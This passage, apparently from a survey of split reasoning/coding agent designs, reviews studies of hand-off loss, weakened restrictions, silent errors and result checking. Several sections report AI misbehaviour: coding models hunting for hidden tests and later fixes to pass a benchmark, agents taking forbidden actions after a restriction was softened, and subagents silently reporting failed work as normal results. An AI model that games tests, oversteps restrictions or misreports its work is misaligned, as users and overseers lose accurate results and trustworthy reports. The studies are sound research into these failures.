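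Fei and colleagues argue that the split becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. On the easiest group of airline tasks, CodeDelegator and CodeAct did about equally well. CodeDelegator beat CodeAct by 11.2 points on the middle group but by only 3.9 on the hardest, which contains 13 tasks. Fei and colleagues also found that CodeAct's longer contexts were associated with more failures on the easiest and hardest tasks. Long contexts may cause failures, but a run already going wrong also tends to get longer.

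### Taking over unfinished work

CodeDelegator discards every trace, even when a new Coder has to retry a failed subtask. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what a record of the earlier work is worth in a similar situation. They had a Qwen model start on 75 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at up to three points per task, such as after its first edit or its first test result. This gave them 181 unfinished jobs. A second model then took over with the edited files, the original task and one of four kinds of hand-off:

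- *Repository only*, with no record of the earlier work
- The *raw trace* of everything the first model had done
- *Summary notes* in ordinary language
- *Structured notes* with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test result and what remains uncertain

The table shows the typical length of the first prompt. For each successor model, it also gives the share of jobs with a correct final result and the typical number of tokens (in millions) the model read over the whole job.

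| Hand-off | First prompt (characters) | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 7,200 | 46.4%, 1.63 | 42.5%, 0.74 | 34.3%, 3.94 |
| Raw trace | 87,000 | 52.5%, 0.81 | 49.2%, 0.30 | 49.2%, 1.66 |
| Summary notes | 9,800 | 51.4%, 0.60 | 44.2%, 0.32 | 43.6%, 2.30 |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 50.8%, 0.66 | 43.6%, 0.32 | 44.8%, 2.30 |

The second model read the most tokens when it received the shortest hand-off, which had no record of the first model's work. It needed many rounds to work out what the first model had changed and why. Adding any of the three kinds of record cut the tokens it read by 42% to 63%, although these figures leave out the tokens used to write the record.

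The effect on accuracy was smaller. The raw trace had the highest success rate with all three successors, but notes produced a statistically clear improvement only for Devstral. In 61 of the 181 jobs, the first model had already fixed the bug and the second only had to avoid breaking the fix. In the 110 jobs that needed finishing, Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than with the files alone.

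No form of context was best in every case. On one bug, only the model given the raw trace succeeded. On another, only the model given the structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the earlier fix. On a third, the raw trace and the summary both worked, but the structured notes failed because they left the test status unclear.

A record of earlier work helped most when the first model had already seen a test fail and tried to fix the problem. Qwen finished 35.5% of these jobs correctly with the files alone, 45.2% with structured notes and 48.4% with the raw trace. There were only 31 such jobs, so the difference between the notes and the trace is a single job. CodeDelegator's diagnostics serve much the same purpose as the structured notes, which suggests that a retry doesn't need the full trace if the diagnosis is good.

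The best hand-off also depends on which model is stronger. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families. The new model always had the original task and the edited files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Switch | Full trace | Summary by the first model | No trace |
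|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 69.2%, $1.61 | 71.8%, $0.75 | 72.4%, $0.81 |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 67.5%, $0.36 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 65.6%, $0.51 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 60.9%, $0.59 |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 81.0%, $0.41 | 79.8%, $0.43 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

A stronger model did better without the weaker model's trace, perhaps because the trace led it to repeat the same mistakes. A reasoning model should therefore probably leave out its own failed attempts at the code when it passes work to a model that codes better. A weaker model did better with the stronger model's trace or a summary of it, so a reasoning model's reasoning is worth including when it passes work to a cheaper, weaker model.

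The user's requirements still need to be passed on when the trace is dropped. In both experiments on unfinished work, the second model always received the full original task, so dropping the trace removed only the record of earlier attempts. In a long conversation, dropping it could also remove the only mention of cancelled orders or the patient's carbon dioxide reading.

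## What the hand-off loses

The reasoning model sometimes leaves a requirement out of its request to the coding model, even though it has the requirement and only needs to copy it. *AppSci-Bench* measures how often this happens in programming. The task is to build a working AI agent for a business. The reasoning model interviews a simulated customer, then hands the programming to a coding model through free-text requests.

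### A missing field name

Most lost context is hard to count, because it is rarely clear which facts a program needed. The researchers therefore tracked the field names that the finished agent uses to receive documents and return answers, since each name either appears in the code or doesn't. For example, documents arrive in a field called `file_data`, and an agent that looks for them under another name has nothing to read. The reasoning model's instructions include this name, but the coding model receives it only if a request mentions it.

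The audit covered 292 builds by seven models and sorted the failures by cause:

- **Hand-off loss:** the reasoning model had the field name, but none of its requests contained it.
- **Elicitation gap:** the reasoning model never got the name from the customer.
- **Implementation error:** the coding model received the name and still got it wrong.

Hand-off loss affected at least 29 builds (9.9%). This is a minimum because the audit counts a failure as the coding model's error whenever a request contained the name, even if that request came after the code. All 29 involved `file_data`, and the rate was 23% on the three of seven tasks that have attached documents. Failures over output field names came from elicitation gaps (19) and implementation errors (6).

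Compliance review, where the agent checks commercial contracts against company policy, accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, out of 42 builds for that task. On a task about customer calls, only 1 build in 42 lost the name. The description of the customer-call task includes an instruction to decode `file_data` to read the transcript, while the description of compliance review has no section on the interface. So the models often dropped the name from their general instructions unless the task description repeated it.

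On compliance review, builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18 out of 1, while the rest averaged 0.44. The loss probably explains only part of this gap, because the weaker models lost the name more often and also did badly on tasks without attachments. Two builds by Claude Opus 4.8 give a fairer comparison, but they are only one pair. In one, the coding model never received the name and wrote code that looked for `content`, `data` or `b64`. The agent couldn't read any of the contracts and scored 0.37. In the other, the request said to decode the "file data", and the agent scored 0.50.

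### Do the strongest models avoid it?

The table shows how many of each model's 18 builds with attached documents lost the name. The last column is each model's average score on all seven tasks, with the harness's self-improvement stage switched on.

| Model | Builds that lost the name | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 53.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 51.6 |
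| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 24.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 10.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 4.9 |

The researchers conclude that strong models are largely immune to this failure. The pattern supports them, but 18 builds is a small sample. A model that lost the name 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of keeping it in all 18. Copying a field name is also an easy test, and a model that passes it may still leave out subtler requirements.

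The researchers also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. There, the model that writes the code can read a file describing the interface, and no build failed to read its attachments. The file may have mattered as much as the single context. The researchers plan to give the same file to the coding model in the split harness, which would show whether the file or the single context matters more.

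Overall scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark takes each test case's lowest score from three separate builds, then averages those scores over all cases.

| Model | Self-improvement | Split harness | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 44.7 | 59.1 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 34.9 | 43.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 39.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 10.1 | 22.3 |
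| GPT-5.5 | Off | 11.9 | 33.3 |

The makers' harnesses usually did better, but Claude Code used two to three times as many tokens when self-improvement was on. With self-improvement off, Opus 5 used about as many tokens in both harnesses and scored four points higher in the split one. That lead came all from one task, checking invoices. Claude Code and Codex can also delegate work to subagents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work.

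The reasoning model may do more harm by failing to obtain requirements than by failing to pass them on. The best model obtained 65% of the requirements from the simulated customer, while people obtained 83%. When the researchers gave Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the full requirements at the start, their scores rose by 7 to 20 points. An integrated design has the same problem, because it also depends on asking the right questions.

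### Deciding what each model needs

Unless the reasoning model passes on everything, it has to decide what the coding model needs. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six agents and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information. The model has to give each agent exactly the pieces it needs, by listing them in one test and by writing the agents' prompts in another. One piece is always a distractor, such as advice on writing prompts, which helps the model writing them but none of the agents.

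The 33 models passed only 17.2% of the tests on average. GPT-5.5 did best, with 62.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 13.9%. These figures overstate the problem for a coding hand-off, because a single missing or extra piece fails the whole scenario. A coding model can often ignore an extra paragraph, though it can't recover a missing fact. When writing prompts, Opus 4.8 included 94% of the required information and GPT-5.5 included 93%, but GPT-5.5 passed far more often because it rarely added anything unnecessary.

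The models were especially likely to leave out background that several agents needed. In the simplest scenarios, with one coder and one reviewer, they failed to assign it to the coder 39% of the time. The rule about cancelled orders is this kind of background. It applies to every calculation on the order file, so it may not seem to belong to any particular request.

Extra information can also do harm. If the coding model receives tests meant only for the reviewer, it can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. In the listing test, models misplaced an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario. *PerspectiveGap* scores only the lists and prompts and doesn't run the agents, so it doesn't measure how often these mistakes would spoil the work. Its automatic scorer can also count a good paraphrase as an omission.

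### Prohibitions that turn into advice

A hand-off can weaken a restriction without omitting it. Suppose a user says not to write to the live order database until a backup has finished. If the coding model is told only that "a backup may still be running", it has no instruction to wait.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in invented office tasks. In one, company policy forbids sending a document outside the company without a security review, and nobody has approved the document yet. One model call identifies the missing approval, a second writes a hand-off, and a third reads the hand-off, but not the full policy, and chooses an action. The first call identified the problem in all 1,296 runs, so any later mistake came from the hand-off or from how the last model used it.

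The researchers varied how the second call wrote the hand-off. The table shows how often the hand-off weakened the restriction or dropped essential details, and how often the last model then chose the forbidden action.

| Hand-off | Restriction weakened (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction passed on in full | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summary with fixed fields | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Summary of a summary | 97.2 | 31.9 |
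| Restriction fitted into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Task repeatedly described as low-risk | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7 | 60.8 |

These rates don't show how often ordinary hand-offs weaken a restriction, because the researchers chose the framings. They also told the last model that warnings alone were no reason to stop. Still, a hand-off can weaken a restriction without leading to a forbidden action. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of runs but led to no forbidden actions. A heavier summary weakened it in every run and led to forbidden actions in 54% of runs.

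Models differed widely in how often they chose the forbidden action. Across all the framings, including the unaltered ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 58% of runs with thinking on, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. Turning thinking on didn't always help. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 made no forbidden choices with thinking off and 12 in 68 runs with it on.

In Agentic Reasoning, a restriction would have to come through the Mind Map's summaries as a restriction, and not just as a related fact.

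### False details and missing failure reports

A request can also contain something false, and the reply can leave out something important. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found both problems in web search. They asked four models from 2025 for simple facts: book publication dates, Nobel laureates' ages, economic growth rates and product launch dates. Half the test sets used older facts the models might remember, and the other half used facts from after their training.

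Each model worked in four ways: without search, as a single agent with search, as a main model that had to delegate every search, and as a main model that could choose when to delegate. The main model and its subagents were instances of the same model, and each subagent returned only its final answer. The table shows average accuracy.

| Arrangement | Older facts (%) | Recent facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
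| No search | 53 | 1 |
| Single agent with search | 77 | 75 |
| Optional delegation | 74 | 64 |
| Forced delegation | 77 | 66 |

Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, better in 10 and equally well in 1. Delegation allowed up to twice as many searches in total, so a lack of searches doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 89% to 35%, and its results on growth rates and books account for more than half of the average drop on recent facts. But Qwen3-30B, the smallest model, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight combinations.

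**The main model added false details.** The questions listed book titles without saying they were books. For a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of a song of that name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified the type of work, it was right 93% of the time for older titles but only 6% for recent ones. Working alone, it also added wrong details to its searches, but less often, and it could correct them after seeing the results.

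**Subagents didn't report failures.** When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. A single agent receives the refusal directly and can try another source. A main model that isn't informed of the refusal may send another subagent to the same page. The affected questions weren't all the same in the two setups, so the gap may have other causes too.

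**The main model did not always accept correct answers.** One model received the right publication year, 2016, and rejected it because it conflicted with the year in its memory, 2022. Main models openly challenged fewer than 1% of correct answers, but they sent the same question out again after 6% to 9% of them. These repeats mainly wasted searches.

The study involved no programming, but the first two problems should also occur with code. A reasoning model might wrongly assume a currency, a date format or the behaviour of a library released after its training. Running the code would expose some wrong assumptions, such as a column name that doesn't exist, but a wrong currency would produce a plausible number. A coding model might also skip 40 rows it couldn't read and report only the total. CodeDelegator's typed result has a field for explaining failures, but this wouldn't help if the Coder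 marked the job as a success. A reasoning model is probably less likely to doubt correct answers when they come from code, because it rarely has a memorised answer to a calculation on a user's file.

KC and Budathoki found some direct evidence that failure records help with code. They tested 31 jobs that were handed over after a failed test and an attempted fix. The most useful record raised Devstral's success rate by 19 percentage points compared with providing only the edited files, although that is only about six jobs.

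*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader classification, which Stojanovska and colleagues summarise as failures of specification, coordination between agents, and verification. Missing field names, weakened restrictions and false details are specification problems, while unreported failures are a coordination problem. Both can leave the reasoning model with a plausible result whose errors only verification would catch.

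### What reduces the loss

Researchers have tried several remedies, with very different results.

| Remedy | What it was meant to improve | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell subagents to report pages they can't open | GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates, with forced delegation | 35% | 44% |
| The same instruction | gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the same questions | 73% | 64% |
| Tell agents not to repeat searches | Share of GPT-5's follow-up searches that were repeats | 4.4% | 6.6% |
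| Have the model list what each agent needs before writing the prompts | Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate on *PerspectiveGap* | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Put the full restriction back into the hand-off | Forbidden actions | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Tell the last model to check for authorisation | Forbidden actions | 85.2% | 1.6% |

General instructions to communicate better had small or inconsistent effects. Even with failure reports, GPT-5 still scored far below the 89% it achieved as a single agent. In *PerspectiveGap*, one worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points on ten simple scenarios, but two other small models didn't pass any scenario with or without examples.

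Restoring the exact restriction worked much better, although the researchers already knew what the restriction was. A harness could do something similar by storing restrictions in a separate field and copying them word for word into every request. In another experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues, adding a clear instruction to stop cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the unmet requirement left them at 73%. A request should therefore include an explicit instruction, such as "do not write to the database until the backup has finished", and not just mention the backup.

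The authorisation check is useful when nobody knows what the hand-off has lost. But it doesn't restore the missing information, so another model that reads the same text without the check could still take the forbidden action.

### Will better models solve the problem?

If the losses come from careless writing, better models should gradually eliminate them. The zero losses for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 support this, but newer models don't always do better. On *PerspectiveGap*, GPT-5.6-Sol passed 36% of the tests, compared with 62% for GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7. If the losses come from keeping contexts separate, they should persist however well the reasoning model writes.

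Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated some of these causes using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history, or eight agents each played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less when they relied on notes. After eight games, the chain of agents had reached roughly the level that the single agent reached after four.

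When each new agent received the complete record of earlier games, it did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm by itself. The length limit wasn't the main problem either, since the game designers could state all the rules in 300 characters. With their notes, the weakest model won 95.8% of its games, compared with 0.6% without them.

Most of the loss came from repeatedly summarising earlier summaries. Each writer had seen only the previous note and its own game. Letting writers read the full record of earlier games recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two strongest of the three models tested this way, on the games where each model had lost most. Telling writers to include evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

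Better models still lost information, but on harder games. A model can pass on only what it has worked out, so it loses most on problems at the edge of its ability. If the same is true of programming, newer models will stop dropping field names but will still write incomplete specifications for problems they only partly understand. This fits Cognition's argument that some decisions only become apparent when writing the code.

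The games involved no programming, and their agents worked one after another instead of under a reasoning model. But the finding is relevant to CodeDelegator's retries, which rely on a short diagnosis. If each Coder's trace were saved in a file, the Delegator could read the full trace after repeated failures without keeping it in context the rest of the time.

An experiment on programming tasks could separate poor writing from the cost of separate contexts. The coding model would stay the same and receive one of three things: the whole conversation, a specification written by someone who has already solved the task, or the reasoning model's own specification. If *A*<sub>full</sub>, *A*<sub>expert</sub> and *A*<sub>own</sub> are the resulting accuracies, then

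*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>own</sub> = (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>expert</sub>) + (*A*<sub>expert</sub> − *A*<sub>own</sub>).

The difference in results between the expert's specification and the model's own measures how much is lost through poor writing. If it shrinks towards zero with each generation of models, even on tasks that are hard for that generation, the weakness is temporary. The difference in results between the whole conversation and the expert's specification measures how much is lost even with a good specification. This second difference could be negative, because a short specification also removes clutter.

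The experiment should also include a version where the coding model can ask the reasoning model questions while it works. If this raises accuracy to the level reached when the coding model sees the whole conversation, the problem is the one-way request, and developers could fix it without merging the two contexts.

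## When the code runs but the answer is wrong

Most information lost in a hand-off won't make the program crash. If the coding model never receives the rule about cancelled orders, its program still reads the file, takes a median and prints a number. This is a *silent error*, where the code runs and the output looks normal but the answer is wrong. A clean run shows only that the computer could carry out the instructions. The program may still answer a different question, use a value the coding model assumed, or pass a test too weak to expose the mistake.

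### How common silent errors are

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured silent errors on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a Python program for each question three times under each of four conditions. An answer counted as exact only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all correct.

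| What the model received | Programs that ran (of 90) | Exact answers | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 71 | 25 | 46 |
| The question and a description of the dataset | 69 | 46 | 23 |
| The same, with up to two retries and the error messages | 90 | 69 | 21 |
| The same, with up to two retries but no error messages | 87 | 69 | 18 |

A description listing the dataset's codes and units cut the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4. A wrong filter selects the wrong data, such as the whole population instead of the labour force, without producing an error message.

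Retries produced 23 more exact answers but hardly reduced silent errors, because the harness retried only when a program failed visibly. Many of those failures were trivial. Without retries, the harness rejected 15 programs for importing a forbidden module. When the model received error messages, it retried 20 times and every program eventually ran, but only 14 gave exact answers, and the other six went from visible failures to silent errors. Error messages made no measurable difference, although the experiment could have missed an effect of about 12 points in either direction.

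*Fail Loudly* (2026) found the same pattern in other kinds of data work. It examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result without reporting any failure. In one example, a program had to combine two top-five rankings but had no key for matching their rows, so it produced a tidy 25-row table with the wrong entries side by side.

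Outside services can cause silent errors too. In *SilentProbe* (2026), agents searched services that returned no rows if the search term wasn't in the service's vocabulary. Of 94 agents that got an empty result, 11 tried another term and none recovered the data. Most answers included some caution, but in 28% of silent failures the agent confidently and falsely reported that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure.

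### A reply the reasoning model can't check

In a split design, the reasoning model may receive only "The median was 41.50", with no program to inspect. If the number is about the right size, there is little to indicate that it is wrong.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then secretly altered every number the code printed. They multiplied or divided each number by a factor of up to two, and in half the problems they also reversed its sign. The models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they had solved correctly without the tool.

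A second test was more like receiving a coding model's reply. The models had to summarise documents they couldn't see, using another model's five-sentence summaries. When a summary contained a false claim, the models repeated it 40.1% of the time.

Models often mentioned the problem in their reasoning and gave the wrong answer anyway. When two Qwen reasoning models answered with an altered number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, respectively, and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that used altered results included a warning.

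Having a harness label a coding model's reply as an unverified claim probably wouldn't help much on its own. Six of the models used the altered numbers far less often when they arrived as information from the user (1.8%) than as tool output (40.2%), but the same change made almost no difference for the false summaries (36.7% against 39.0%).

Models also make the opposite mistake of keeping their own wrong answer when the tool is right. *When to Trust Tools?* found that this accounted for at least 15% of errors for every combination of four models and four datasets, so general distrust of tools would cause other errors. Yang and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction, which told models to check conflicting results with further tool calls. It cut the models' use of altered numbers from 40.2% to 30.4% without lowering accuracy when the tool was right. The further calls went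 to the same faulty tool, so an independent check might do better.

### A matrix that "cannot be diagonalised"

An example from the MSARL paper shows how one unchecked message can ruin a solution. The task is to compute *A*<sup>27</sup> + *A*<sup>31</sup> + *A*<sup>40</sup>, where *A* is the matrix with rows (3, 7) and (−1, −2).

Multiplying *A* by itself gives a matrix with rows (2, 7) and (−1, −3). Multiplying by *A* once more gives *A*<sup>3</sup> = −*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. Therefore:

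- *A*<sup>27</sup> = (*A*<sup>3</sup>)<sup>9</sup> = −*I*
- *A*<sup>31</sup> = (*A*<sup>3</sup>)<sup>10</sup>*A* = *A*
- *A*<sup>40</sup> = (*A*<sup>3</sup>)<sup>13</sup>*A* = −*A*

The last two cancel, so the answer is −*I*.

Wang and colleagues describe how a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, got this wrong when it used code. Its plan was to diagonalise *A*, which means rewriting it in a form that makes high powers easy to calculate. The model then got an error message that the matrix is not diagonalisable, and accepted this.

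The message was false. The eigenvalues of *A* are the roots of its characteristic polynomial, λ<sup>2</sup> − λ + 1, which are (1 + *i*√3)/2 and (1 − *i*√3)/2. A two-by-two matrix with two different eigenvalues can always be diagonalised if complex numbers are allowed.

The model wrote this polynomial as λ<sup>2</sup> − λ + 2. It next used *A*<sup>2</sup> = *A* − *I*, which follows from the correct polynomial but contradicts the one it had just written. It then made up a rule that each exponent could be replaced by its remainder after division by 2. This turned the three powers into *A*, *A* and *I*, which add up to a matrix with rows (7, 14) and (−2, −3). The rule would work only if *A*<sup>2</sup> were *I*, but the powers of *A* repeat every six steps.

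The wrong answer would have passed a check on its form, since it is also a two-by-two matrix of whole numbers. A direct calculation would have exposed the mistake, because Python can multiply whole-number matrices exactly without diagonalising them. If a coding model had returned only the statement that *A* "cannot be diagonalised", the reasoning model could still have caught the error by working out the eigenvalues, but only if something had prompted it to check.

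This is one example from a very small model. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven larger models on 1,000 competition problems where code helps but isn't enough. Access to code raised the average share of correct final answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. But when GPT-5 judged the reasoning in solutions with correct answers, it preferred those written without code 52.4% of the time. With code, models made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors of logic and unsupported assumptions. For instance, a model might check many cases with a program and treat the pattern as proven.

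The average difference is small, and the judge preferred the solutions with code for two of the seven models. The researchers also read 70 correct solutions, selected as among the most likely to use code in place of reasoning, and found that 54.3% did. Training GPT-4.1 to prefer better-argued solutions partly corrected the habit. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original's 58.2% of the time, and the model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6%.

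### How errors add up

A long task may need many calls to the coding model. Suppose each call has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that ten calls are all right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

Now add a check that catches a share *d* of the errors, followed by one retry that is right with probability *r*. If *p* is the chance that the first attempt is right, the chance that a call ends up right is

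*p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*,

as long as the check never rejects a right answer. With a check that catches 80% of errors, the results are:

| After an error is caught | Each call right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| The retry is right 95% of the time | 98.8% | 89% |
| The retry is right 50% of the time | 97.0% | 74% |
| The retry always fails | 95.0% | 60% |

The first row assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, but there is good evidence against this. In *Confident and Wrong*, Aman Mehta (2026) had four models each try to fix 50 software bugs five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its fixes failed. If each run had independently had a 56% chance of failing, this would have happened on only about three bugs. Most of GPT-5's failures (68%) were on those 19 bugs, where running it again would have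 been little use.

Wrong fixes for the same bug were also much more alike than fixes for different bugs. This is weaker evidence, since any two fixes for the same bug are likely to share some code. Still, a retry should change something, such as the model, the specification or the method.

Related errors may make the 60% figure too low for a chain. If one misunderstanding would spoil all ten calls, the calls tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that all ten are right could be as high as 95%. For retries, related errors may mean that the 89% figure is too high.

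A check is useful even when retries always fail, because the system can warn the user. A check that catches 80% of errors reduces the share of ten-call chains that contain an error and give no warning from about 40% to about 7%.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests. A model can then learn to look for the answer instead of working it out. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested this with 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Eight models from five developers, among them DeepSeek and Kimi models, attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Gui removed later versions of the code and blocked network access so that there was no answer to find.

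Nearly every model looked anyway, searching the project's history for a later fix, or the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. In one run, DeepSeek's model reasoned that the setup looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. Models made more attempts on harder tasks, and the two tasks with no attempts were among the easiest. The Claude baseline did nothing suspicious apart from looking up installed packages on a task about a failed build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

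Gui's definition is broad. Listing the machine's installed libraries can fall into the most serious category, though programmers often have good reason to do it. Looking for an existing fix is also sensible when nobody has asked for an original one. The study doesn't include any GPT models, but its results are another reason to keep a subtask's tests and expected answers out of the coding model's execution environment.

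### A better model or a testing tool?

In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Achint Mehta (2026) compared more reasoning with more testing as ways to prevent errors. In 90 runs, agents built the same web application from one detailed specification. A person graded each result on 14 features, for a maximum of 42 points.

The choice of model mattered most. The three Claude models averaged about 41 points, while two runs with smaller Qwen models scored 37 and 24. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning effort by one level increased the number of runs that were perfect on the first try from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, and cost 9% to 29% more.

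Some agents also had a tool for testing the application in a browser. With Opus 4.7, the tool raised the median cost by 42% at the lower effort level and 68% at the higher one, without improving the score. More than half of all first-try failures involved installing the application or packaging it in a container, which the browser tool couldn't detect. A test that built the container might have caught many of them. So the result is stronger evidence against this tool than against testing in general.

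Extra effort didn't always help either. When the instructions included a short paragraph asking for an attractive design, only 1 of 6 high-effort runs was perfect, compared with 6 of 6 without that request. The study covers one application and one grader, and the runs weren't randomly assigned. The agents tested their own work rather than having someone else test it.

### Comparing the checks

Developers can check a coding model's result in at least four ways. The table shows how each would probably handle four mistakes in the order file example.

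| Mistake | Return schema | Second program from the same request | Test based on the conversation | Reasoning model reads the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a table instead of one number | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Takes the mean instead of the median | Misses it | Probably catches it | Catches it | Probably catches it |
| Counts cancelled orders because the request left out the rule | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the test includes a cancelled order | Probably catches it |
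| Misreads the code for "cancelled" | Misses it | Catches it only if the second program reads the code differently | Catches it if the tester knows the codes | Misses it unless the model knows the codes |

**Return schemas** add almost no overhead, but they check only the form of a result. CodeDelegator's schema, for example, could accept a price table in which prices had been filled in wrongly. Every silent error in Necula's experiment came from output that had passed its format check. A vague schema can also make right answers look wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, the required format didn't specify how to label rankings or units, and the scoring program rejected answers that used other reasonable labels. This lowered the measured accuracy of the setup with retries and error messages by 23.4 points.

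**Recomputing by a second method** can catch wrong numbers. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, had five models write programs for quantum computing problems, then compared each result with that of a trusted conventional program. When the results differed, the model tried again. Checking and retrying substantially raised the success rate but took much more computation. Stronger models crashed less often, and more of their remaining failures were inaccurate numbers, so such checks may become more important as models improve.

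Baresi and colleagues already had a reliable second program, which most users won't have. If the coding model has to write the second program from the same request, it may misread the request in the same way again, as GPT-5 seems to have done on the 19 bugs. The second program should at least use a different method, and preferably come from a different model.

**Tests by someone other than the coder** can include facts that the coder never received. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program that an agent wrote and people checked with several kinds of test. Some compared its output with answers worked out by hand, some checked properties that must always hold, and others were *metamorphic tests*, which change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. In the order file, adding a cancelled order shouldn't change the median, and doubling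 every price should double it. The paper credits these tests, not the agent's assurances, with making the program trustworthy, but it describes a single project and has no comparison version built without them.

Having the coder write its own test seems less useful. Aman Mehta told GPT-5 to write a failing test before attempting each fix, and its success rate stayed at 44%, though the number of bugs on which all five attempts failed fell from 19 to 16. In a split design, the reasoning model could write the tests, because it has the whole conversation. It could still omit a requirement it had overlooked or never learned.

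**Showing the code to the reasoning model** adds only a few hundred tokens for a short program. It lets the model notice, for example, that the program never removes cancelled orders. Cognition's separate reviewer finds bugs, which suggests that reading code is worthwhile.

But models can misread code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a loop that reads a character before checking whether its position is within bounds. In several runs, Gemini models concluded that the check made the read safe. The researchers translated models' explanations into formal logic and tested them automatically. On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, this caught six of an agent's eight wrong verdicts. However, they didn't verify that the claims in an explanation matched the code. The models were old, and newer ones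 probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Which check is worth its cost?

The answer depends on how much harm a wrong result would do. Let *e* be the chance that a result is wrong, *d* the share of wrong results the check catches, and *f* the share of right results it wrongly rejects. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *R* the cost of redoing the work, and *L* the loss from using a wrong result. If redoing the work always gives a right result, the check pays for itself when

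*ed*(*L* − *R*) > *c* + (1 − *e*)*fR*.

For example, suppose the original program and a second one each cost 2 cents, 5% of results are wrong, and comparing the two programs' results catches 80% of errors but rejects 5% of right answers. The second program is worth running if a wrong answer would cost more than about 54 cents. An error in a ventilator setting would certainly cost more than that, though an error in a rough chart might not.

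The formula overestimates the value of checks that often raise false alarms, because redoing work can also spoil a right answer. When Aman Mehta gave models a bug report for code that was already fixed, they edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. A coding model may do the same when a check wrongly rejects its work.

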